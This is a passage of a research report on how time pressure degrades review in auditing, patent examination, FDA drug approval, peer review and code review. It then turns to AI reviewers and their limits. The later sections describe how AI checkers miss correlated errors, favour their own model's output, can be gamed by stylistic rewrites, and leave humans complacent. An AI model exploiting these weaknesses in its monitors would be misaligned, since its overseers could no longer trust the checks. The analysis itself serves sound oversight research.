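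These two figures are consistent because the committees reject most papers. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers in a hundred and they disagree about 23. Then each accepts 11 or 12 papers that the other rejects, nearly half of its list. If the committees had picked papers at random, they would have disagreed about 37.5 in a hundred. So reviewers in 2021 did much better than chance, but an author with a borderline paper still depended heavily on luck.

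The 2014 experiment had given a similar result, although the field grew enormously between the two. This is some evidence against the idea that more submissions always make reviewing worse. But agreement between committees doesn't measure how well they detect errors, because two committees can agree on a paper and miss the same mistake, or disagree about a paper with no mistakes because one finds the topic more interesting.

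The experiment also came before language models were in common use. Repeating it now would show whether decisions have become more arbitrary. But if many reviewers consulted the same model, the committees might agree more often simply because they relied on the same output.

### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists have to test their own ideas before peer review, and AI may be putting pressure on that earlier stage too. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed scientists for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The 637 respondents were all in the US or UK, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research.

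Gamble writes that nearly half of the respondents also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. They also found substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists already spend part of the time they save on checking the AI's work.

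The savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells many of the tools involved. Still, the answers resemble what Humlum and Vestergaard found among Danish workers, who mostly used saved time for more work. Scientists have a particular reason to use it for new research instead of reviewing. Farooq and Iqbal point out that publications lead to jobs and promotion, while reviewing brings almost no reward. So when writing gets faster, scientists can produce more papers even if no employer has raised a target.

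A backlog can grow without any failure of checking. A hypothesis that is waiting for a laboratory test misleads nobody, and the delay may mean that scientists are holding to their standards. The risk is that they start to publish ideas with less testing to clear the backlog, and rely on reviewers who are busy with other papers to notice what is missing.

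## What do auditors and government examiners do when review time is cut?

Auditors, patent examiners and drug reviewers worked under time pressure long before AI tools existed. With less time per item, many of them check less. The best study found that US patent examiners with less time also approve more applications of doubtful quality. The evidence from auditing and drug approval is similar but weaker, and staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dispute the evidence about their agency.

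Auditing and government examination offer a cleaner test than software or science of the last link in the chain, whether less checking lets more errors through. Software is a harder case because AI changed the amount of code, who wrote it and the tools used to review it, all within a couple of years. A patent examiner who is promoted does much the same job with fewer hours for each application.

### Time budgets and shortcuts in audit

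An accounting firm plans an audit with a time budget, which allots hours to each part of the work. If an auditor has eight hours for a test that needs twelve, they can ask for more time and risk looking like a poor performer, work the extra four hours without recording them, or do less than the test requires. Accounting researchers call the last option a reduced audit quality act. Examples include examining only 20 invoices from a sample of 40, accepting a client's weak explanation, and signing off a test without finishing it (premature sign-off).

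Pietsch and Messier (2017) treat budgets and deadlines as separate kinds of time pressure on auditors, and cite a view that deadlines may threaten audit quality more. A firm can relieve deadline pressure by adding staff, but that uses up the budget faster. In *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, Kelly, Margheim and Pattison found that senior auditors had felt deadline pressure more often than budget pressure over the previous year, while junior staff had felt both about equally often.

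Many auditors admit to taking shortcuts. Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed staff at the Big Eight, the largest accounting firms of the time, and concluded that signing off audit steps before completing them was not uncommon but did not appear to be frequent. Auditors usually did it because they thought the step inessential or had run short of time. Willett and Page, in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, questioned people who had recently passed their final accountancy exams in England and Wales and found an "appreciable incidence" of similar behavior. Respondents' reasons for considering it included budget pressure (60.5%), work that seemed unimportant (41.1%) and boredom (30.3%).

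Skipping a truly unnecessary step does no harm, so counting shortcuts may overstate the damage. But an auditor who is short of time has a motive to decide that a step is unnecessary.

The damage probably grows faster as budgets get tighter. *Auditor time budget pressure* (Otley and Pierce, 1996) reports that behavior that reduces audit quality became sharply more frequent among practicing auditors as budgets became nearly impossible to meet. A firm could therefore trim its budgets several times with little visible effect, then do a lot of harm with one more cut. Otley and Pierce found far more of this behavior than Kelley and Margheim had in an earlier survey, though cultural differences may explain part of the gap.

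Not all surveys have found that tight time budgets lead to worse audits. In *The effects of time budget pressure, organisational-professional conflict, and organisational commitment*, Svanberg and Öhman (2016) found that experienced Swedish auditors under pressure recorded fewer hours than they had worked, but did not commit more acts that reduce audit quality. Only 21.4% of the auditors they approached replied, and those who had committed such acts may have been less willing to reply or to admit them.

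Unrecorded hours protect this year's audit but harm the next one. The firm's records make eight hours look like enough, so it budgets eight again and sees no need to hire. Unpaid work can keep a staff shortage out of an audit firm's records, just as faster work did at the bank that Oliva and Sterman studied.

All of these surveys depend on people admitting to misconduct. *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* reports a field experiment with 63 public accountants in which time pressure and task complexity combined to make audits less effective. This might explain why earlier studies of time pressure conflicted, if some used simple tasks and others used hard ones. The researchers did not recruit firms or auditors at random, and they considered their measure of complexity imperfect.

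### When companies had to file sooner

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created something close to a natural experiment when it made larger listed companies publish their annual reports sooner. Two rule changes shortened the deadline from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75, and to 60 for the largest companies. Auditors had to finish earlier even though the accounts were no simpler to audit.

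Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, measured earnings quality in the annual reports of the affected companies. Earnings quality is roughly how far a company's reported profit reflects its real performance instead of optimistic estimates. It fell after the rule changes, but only at companies whose auditors had fewer days between the year-end and their report. The new deadline made no difference to companies that already finished early enough. One would expect this pattern if lost time lowered earnings quality, and it is hard to explain by a general decline in accounting over the same years.

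The effect was stronger for the smaller companies under the new deadlines, and after the first change than after the second. Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said complex valuations were hard to obtain and evaluate under time pressure. An auditor can confirm a bank balance in minutes but needs more time to question a client's estimate of what an asset will be worth.

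Lambert and colleagues interpret lower earnings quality as a sign of weaker audits. It could also mean that the companies' own accountants had less time and produced worse figures, while the audits stayed as rigorous as before. According to *Unexpected Consequences*, the SEC was also tightening requirements for both accounts and audits in 2003 and 2004, so auditors had more work and less time to do it.

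*Unexpected Consequences* also found harm at smaller companies that the new deadlines did not cover. Audit firms have limited staff, and firms with many clients on the faster schedule moved people to those clients from the others. A manager who checked quality only on the urgent audits would have missed this harm. The same could happen in a software team that moves its best reviewers to a launch and leaves other changes to whoever is free.

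### AI tools in financial audit

Auditors are getting AI tools that could save them some time. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2025), the UK's audit regulator, says the tools have "significant potential to enhance audit quality" when firms use them responsibly. Deloitte's audit teams use AI to summarize board minutes and extract information from complex contracts, according to a press report on CAalley, a website for Indian accountants.

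The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looked at how the six largest UK firms certify automated tools before staff use them in audits. According to CAalley, the FRC encouraged the firms to define metrics for the effect of AI tools on audit quality, which suggests that such metrics were missing or inadequate. Certification can establish that a tool reads contracts accurately, but not that auditors who use it find more misstatements, because they may rely on it too much or use the saved hours for something else.

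The FRC has since issued guidance on generative AI and on agents that carry out multi-step tasks. According to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, firms decide under the guidance how much checking each tool needs, and remain as accountable for the audit as before.

There is no sign so far that AI tools have made audits at the largest firms worse. ICAEW's *FRC publishes annual audit firm inspection results* (2025) reports that the regulator found quality still improving at those firms but saw a risk that smaller firms were falling further behind. Inspectors look at a selection of finished audits, so they would probably notice a widespread drop in standards but could miss a rare, serious error. Their results also can't show whether AI contributed to the improvement.

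AI could put auditors under more pressure, most likely through fees. Otley and Pierce found that clients' expectations about fees affected whether auditors could meet their budgets. If clients hear that AI reads contracts in seconds and expect a discount, a firm may cut its budgets before it knows how much time the tool saves. Miller and colleagues heard from software developers whose managers had tightened deadlines in much the same way.

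### Patent examiners who get less time with each promotion

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious in light of earlier patents and publications, known as prior art. Under US law, the examiner must grant the patent unless they can give a reason to reject it. The average examiner spends 19 hours on an application, including reading it, searching for prior art, writing up any rejection and answering the applicant's arguments.

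The US Patent Office expects examiners to work faster as they move up its pay grades, and checks their output against a quota every two weeks. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions to estimate what happens when examiners have less time. The data cover about 1.2 million applications that roughly 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. The hours below are for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, but the grant rates cover all fields.

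| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

As examiners rise from the lowest to the highest of these grades, they lose about half their time per application and grant 10 to 19 more patents per hundred applications. This is a large increase, given that the office granted 68% of all applications in the data.

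Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at an earlier grade, because senior and junior examiners could differ in many ways that would distort a simple comparison. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners shouldn't be getting stronger applications. The researchers also tested several other explanations.

- **Experience.** Examiners might become more lenient with age. But grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while examiners stayed at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's rate was more than five points lower than on arrival.
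- **Higher pay.** Examiners also get raises within a grade, with no cut in their time. Grant rates did not keep climbing with those raises.
- **Less supervision.** Examiners gain the right to sign off their own decisions only at the last two steps in the table. By then the grant rate had already risen by 14.8 of the 18.6 points.
- **Promotion of lenient examiners.** The office might promote people because they grant more patents. But those who rose fastest tended to grant fewer.

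Some doubt remains because many examiners pass through the lower grades within a year, so estimates of the separate effects of experience and promotion at those grades depend on the examiners who moved up more slowly. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would change in the same direction at every promotion and then stop changing.

A higher grant rate could mean that examiners with less time make more errors, or that examiners with plenty of time reject good applications. To distinguish these, Frakes and Wasserman looked at how examiners worked and what happened to the patents. After a promotion, examiners found a smaller share of the prior art themselves and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because the examiner often has to combine several earlier sources. The inventions they approved were also less likely to be approved by the European and Japanese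 patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. So the extra patents were worse than average, although some of them were surely valid.

Grant rates fall when examiners stay at one grade for a long time, which is encouraging. Examiners may be learning how to build a case for rejection, then losing some of the hours they need for it at the next promotion. If so, skill can make up for part of the lost time.

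Frakes and Wasserman also told congressional staff that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by an estimated 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). This estimate is less certain than the effect of promotions because it assumes that examiners would use the added time as they use the longer hours allotted at lower grades, and that applicants would not change what they submit.

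### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to collect fees from drug companies to pay for more staff. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews of new drugs. Unlike the patent examiners, FDA reviewers therefore got additional colleagues along with their time limits. The deadline was 12 months (later ten) for standard drugs and six months for drugs that promised an important advance. The FDA had to meet it for nine drugs in ten or risk losing fee income.

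In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadline had more safety problems later. Of these drugs, 14% received a "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted to leaving out four or five warnings, but said the agency's own records were missing many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for the 226 others. When Carpenter added drugs approved through 2007, the rates rose to 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms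 safety flags for last-minute meds*. The ratio between the two groups' rates therefore fell from nearly five to three, and then to about two.

The corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs with problems in one group and 11 in the other. If three fewer drugs in the first group had problems and three more in the second did, the gap would fall from about ten points to about five, so a dispute over a few warnings or approval dates matters a great deal. The two sides seem to have disagreed about dates too. An FDA official said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data were approved then.

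FDA officials also denied that deadlines had much force. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation, called them "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug that wasn't ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Earlier that year, the official in charge of new drug reviews had authorized managers to miss a deadline if necessary.

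The timing of approvals suggests that the deadlines influenced reviewers. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, compared reviews before and after the 1992 law. After the law, urgent drugs still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the chance dropped again once the deadline had passed. Before the law, approval had been unusually unlikely in the sixth month.

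The same study followed 337 drugs after approval. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines most impair the last stage of review, when the FDA settles the label's wording and plans how to manage a drug's risks. A rushed reviewer may therefore approve a drug correctly but miss a warning that doctors need.

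Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reexamined the question in *Time Enough for Safety* and came to the opposite conclusion. They found clear errors in the data and objected that Carpenter and colleagues had left out other obvious influences on drug safety. When they corrected the data and included those influences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also argued against the 2008 study, so the critics had a stake in the result, but errors in so small a dataset are still a serious problem. This evidence alone does not establish that the FDA's deadlines caused harm.

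*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found a similar pattern where no official deadline applied. Across the US, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major holidays. They rose in the US in the week before Thanksgiving and in Asia in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had this effect in the other region.

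Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The researchers think regulators were trying to finish pending work. When regulators had approved few drugs before December, they approved especially many that month, and those drugs had even more reports of harm. The December drugs did not seem more novel or complex than others, and drug companies did not appear to time their applications to get a December decision.

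Reports of side effects are a rough measure of safety, because a popular drug collects more of them even if it is no more dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore also ran checks that adjusted for how widely US patients used each drug. Their estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year is much less certain than their finding about timing. It also leaves out any benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, some haste could prevent more deaths than it causes.

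### AI at the FDA

The FDA now wants to use AI to make reviews much shorter. In June 2025 it gave staff an AI assistant called Elsa. The FDA said it was already using the tool to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and shorten scientific evaluations. Commissioner Marty Makary told staff in an email that they could use it to "reduce the overall time to complete scientific review", according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews* describes a more ambitious plan in which AI would make the first assessment of an application.

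Fierce Biotech reported early problems with Elsa. When asked to name the agency's leaders, it listed people who had left, and an insider said its summaries of approved products were only partly accurate at best. A reviewer who knows the drug may notice such mistakes, but one who uses the summary to avoid reading the full file, which can run to 100,000 pages, may miss them.

The FDA was losing staff at the same time. It laid off 3,500 employees in April 2025, including some involved in drug review, and the president's 2026 budget proposed cutting its funding by about 4%, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*. By the time of the "rapid or instant" plan, the agency had missed several review deadlines that year. Missed deadlines are a nuisance for companies and patients, but they also mean that staff had not rushed every decision.

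In 2026 the FDA introduced Elsa 4.0 and a shared data platform called HALO. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks that together they could change how reviewers find and use information, making it more important for companies to submit consistent, traceable data. A reviewer who can trace a claim to its source in seconds could have more time to question it, depending on how much work the FDA gives each reviewer.

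It will be hard to tell what effect Elsa has on drug safety, because the FDA changed its tools and its staffing in the same year and black-box warnings may come years after approval. The FDA could learn more, and sooner, by having reviewers re-examine a sample of completed applications, with and without Elsa and with different amounts of time, and comparing how many known safety problems they find.

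### What applies to a flood of AI-made work

The patent examiners lost time without gaining better tools, so the size of the effect on them is a poor guide to how time cuts would affect AI-assisted review. If software found all the relevant prior art in a minute, an examiner could probably lose many hours without granting more bad patents.

A hurried reviewer's default action probably matters in any field. A patent examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent, and a code reviewer can approve a change with one click but has to explain an objection, so in both cases lack of time tends to let errors through. If the producer had to prove that an item was acceptable before it could go ahead, lack of time would more often cause delay. Reviewers might still lower the standard of proof when the queue got long, as some auditors do when they sign off on tests they have not finished.

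In one respect, AI could make matters worse for safety reviewers than they were for these professions, because AI tools increase the number of items to review as well as cutting the time for each. Promoting a patent examiner cuts the time for each application but does not bring more applications into the Patent Office.

Reviewers of AI-made work may also find it harder to use experience to compensate for having less time per review. Patent examiners had years at one grade to learn to spot weak applications. People who review AI-written code or research have to learn how a model tends to go wrong, and may have only a few months before it is replaced by a new model that makes different mistakes.

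## Can AI reviewers replace the lost human checking?

The best AI reviewers now find roughly 70% to 80% of the errors that researchers plant in scientific papers. They can also read every item on the day it arrives, so they could do some of the checking that overloaded people no longer do. But different models tend to miss the same errors, and people who work with an automated checker often check less themselves.

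### What AI reviewers find

Human reviewers sometimes find very little. In an experiment at ICML, a major machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, according to Kim and colleagues, who ran the experiment. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could identify certain flaws. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) describes early tests of GPT-4 on short computer science papers, each with one planted error, ranging from mathematical slips to mistaken concepts.

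AI reviewers can also cover every submission to a conference. In 2026 AAAI, a large AI conference, trialed AI reviews on all 22,977 of its main-track submissions, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Survey participants preferred these reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

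Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues have since planted 357 errors in 30 recent full-length papers and tested twelve AI reviewers on them (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). The errors ranged from a changed sign on a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. The best system in astrophysics, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, found 70.6% of the errors in those papers. Another system did best in machine learning, where it found 81.1%. The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

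Two other tests gave similar results. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, and the best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper.

These percentages depend on how hard the researchers made the errors to find. Models found Litvak's first batch of errors so easily that he replaced them with subtler ones. The tests compared AI systems only with one another, so they don't show how many of the same errors a human reviewer would have caught.

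Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared AI reviewers with human ones by having 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. The top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in the human reviews. The comparison may favor the AI reviewers, because they were told to make at most five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained nearly nine. A reviewer who lists only the strongest points will usually have a better average.

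### When the experts' answers were wrong

An AI system can also check a result by working it out from scratch. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that experts had already solved. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were initially marked wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in all of these cases. Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right in the end, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

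This could add a kind of checking that reviewers rarely have time for. A typical problem in the set would take a leading expert up to about a day, and few unpaid referees would spend that long on one calculation. But the method works only for questions with a definite answer, and when the answers differ, someone has to find out which is right. It also misses any error that the expert and the model share, because their answers will match.

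### Missing information and false alarms

AI reviewers are weaker at noticing what a paper leaves out. Eleven systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors Litvak planted, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper he had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A careful reader would ask about this, because researchers who measure many things and report only the ones that worked can make a chance result look like a discovery.

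AI reviewers are also weak at checking references. In astrophysics, the system that Zubeldia and colleagues built caught 46.7% of misrepresented citations, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Theirs was the only one that always had to fetch and read the cited papers. The gap disappeared in machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seems to be better.

Using many AI reviewers catches more errors but leaves people with more comments to sort. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. A person spending two minutes on each comment would need about 12 hours per paper, although software could merge the duplicates. Many comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues did, and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. Nguyen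 and colleagues studied a public tool whose users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked and complained mostly about false alarms and nitpicking.

### AI scores as a basis for decisions

A reviewer that is good at finding errors may still be a poor judge of whether to accept a paper. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) found that a panel of AI reviewers matched a conference's decisions for 81.8% of papers, close to the 83.9% for the average human reviewer. But the conference had based its decisions partly on its human reviewers' scores. Also, as with the two NeurIPS committees, agreement does not measure how well reviewers find errors.

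Baumann and colleagues argue that nobody should use today's AI systems to produce paper reviews. They set two minimum conditions: AI reviewers must keep the variety of opinion that human reviewers provide, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. In their tests, current systems failed both. Scores from different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. When a model rewrote papers and changed only the style, their AI scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

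The second result is a strong argument against letting AI scores decide anything important, because authors will learn what raises their scores. It is a weaker argument against using AI to look for errors. If an AI reviewer reports that equation 7 has the wrong sign, a person can check the equation, and authors can't correct a real error by polishing the prose.

### What happened in code review

At the company with the doubling target, automated review spread to most pull requests, but the records could not show what it caught. Two studies of open-source projects looked at how AI reviewers changed the work.

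*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects before and after AI reviewers arrived. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines in projects that adopted AI gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in those that moved quickly to AI agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on an earlier generation of AI reviewers.

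Review quality did not improve by the measure Zhong and colleagues used, "review smells", which are warning signs such as very large changes or missing descriptions. After AI reviewers arrived, between 69% and 76% of human-only reviews had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the difference came from one smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A tool that reviews everything will trigger it automatically. The smell may be a fair warning about relying on one point of view, but it does not show that more bugs got past review, which the study did not measure.

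The gain in speed is also uncertain because it was measured as waiting time divided by the size of the change, and AI agents tended to take part in larger changes. A two-day wait counts as ten days per thousand lines for a 200-line change but only one day per thousand lines for a 2,000-line change.

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied an AI reviewer that GitHub released in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers who adopted it with 1,902 who did not. The adopters then handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising.

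So the tool did not reduce the maintainers' workload, possibly because quick feedback encouraged people to submit more. Woods's law of stretched systems, which holds that people use new capacity to take on more work, would predict this. However, maintainers chose whether to use the tool, and some may have adopted it because their projects were getting busier.

Human-written changes merged slightly faster when the tool had reviewed them, but reviewed changes from automated accounts merged more slowly than unreviewed ones. Most of these accounts ran simple rule-based programs, so the result may not apply to AI agents that write code.

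### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

A team that doesn't trust one AI reviewer can add another, but the benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each catches 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 40% of 40%, which is 16%, so together they catch 84%. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still catch only 60%. In general, the share that both miss is

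*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*),

where *m* is the share that each one misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.39, the two reviewers catch about 75%.

That figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the mistakes of nine AI judges on a labeling task. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as *k* correlated ones is roughly

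*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*),

which gives about 2.2 for the nine. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total. If their mistakes had been independent, there should have been less than one such item.

The planted-error tests show the same problem. Individually, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues combined caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. Together they caught 83.3%, but they would have caught more than 99% if their misses had been independent. Some of this shortfall would occur even if the models were less similar, because very subtle errors are hard for any reviewer to find. Adding more models therefore helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

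Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of test questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them. A review team can avoid outvoting a correct objection by investigating every objection, though it then has to investigate every false alarm too.

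The overlap in models' errors varies by task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics set, but that there was no question they all got wrong in a graduate-level science set. The science questions were multiple-choice, so with dozens of models, at least one would often be right by luck.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing three people with three AI systems could therefore lose many distinct criticisms, even if each AI review is better than each human one. A single AI reviewer covered about as many of a human reviewer's points as a second human did (27.1% and 25.8%), so a mixed panel may be better than an all-human or all-AI one.

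### Models that check their own work

Another problem is that an AI reviewer may be checking work produced by the same model or a closely related one. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the errors its own model tends to make. The three planted-error tests used outside papers with deliberately inserted errors, so their detection rates may overstate how well a model would catch errors in its own work.

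*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested different combinations of reviewers on 150 errors planted in AI-written code, tutorials and scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one. The evidence is weak, because Song worked alone and could not verify some of the records of the same-model reviews.

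Models also tend to prefer their own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and that GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from the same family. Some other models showed no bias of this kind. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges may have preferred answers that resembled what they would have written. Using an AI reviewer from another developer is a sensible precaution, but it can still miss many of the same errors.

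### The people who remain

Most organizations that use AI reviewers keep a person to make the final decision. That person's attention may fade for two reasons.

The first is automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on this and concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A reviewer with a long queue faces the same competition for attention.

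Zhong and colleagues saw something similar in the projects they studied. When AI agents started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the change was then merged. The reviewer may have been right, but had apparently not confirmed that the bug existed or that the change fixed it.

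The second reason is that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Code review is a different task, so these rates won't apply to it. But an AI reviewer that removes most errors before a person looks will also make errors rare, and the better it works, the rarer they will be.

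The example team from earlier has 160 changes a week, 16 of which contain a serious error. Its reviewers would catch 60% of these errors with full time for each change, and perhaps 37.5% if they rush. Suppose the team adds an AI tool that checks each change first, and the reviewers come to rely on it so much that they catch only 20% of the errors it misses.

| Who checks | Serious errors that escape each week |
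|---|---|
| People with full time | 6.4 |
| People in a rush | 10 |
| Tool that catches 70%, no people | 4.8 |
| Tool that catches 70%, then people with full time | 1.9 |
| Tool that catches 70%, then people who rely on it | 3.8 |
| Tool that catches 40%, no people | 9.6 |
| Tool that catches 40%, then people who rely on it | 7.7 |

A tool that catches 70% of the errors that authors actually make helps even if people become complacent. If the tool catches only 40%, complacent people using it still do better than people in a rush without it, but worse than people with enough time. So the tool's value depends on both its catch rate and how much time people would otherwise have had for checking.

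The table probably makes combined review look a little too good. It is based on the assumption that people find the errors the tool missed as easily as any others, but those errors may be harder to find. The figures are also averages. If the tool always misses one type of error, only a human reviewer can catch it, and that reviewer no longer expects to find anything.

### Proofs that a computer can check

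Automated checking can be fully reliable for mathematical theorems whose proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated axioms, even if an AI system wrote thousands of lines that nobody has read. This relies on the kernel being correct, but it is small enough for many people to examine.

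In 2026 AI agents proved what Chandra and colleagues call the "dying percolation conjecture", and the proof has a Lean version. The conjecture concerns an infinite grid in which each link between neighboring points is open with probability *p*. When *p* is small, the open links form only finite clusters. Above a critical value, *p*c, an infinite cluster appears. Let *θ*(*p*) be the probability that a given point belongs to an infinite cluster. The theorem is that *θ*(*p*c) = 0 in every dimension from two upward, so no infinite cluster exists exactly at the critical value.

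A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means this. Mathematicians define *p*c as the upper limit of the values of *p* for which *θ*(*p*) = 0. If someone wrote "lower limit" by mistake, *p*c would be zero, and the statement would be easy to prove because a grid with no open links has no infinite cluster. Lean would accept a very short proof of a statement that looked just like the conjecture. The reviewer must also check that nobody has added an axiom that assumes the result.

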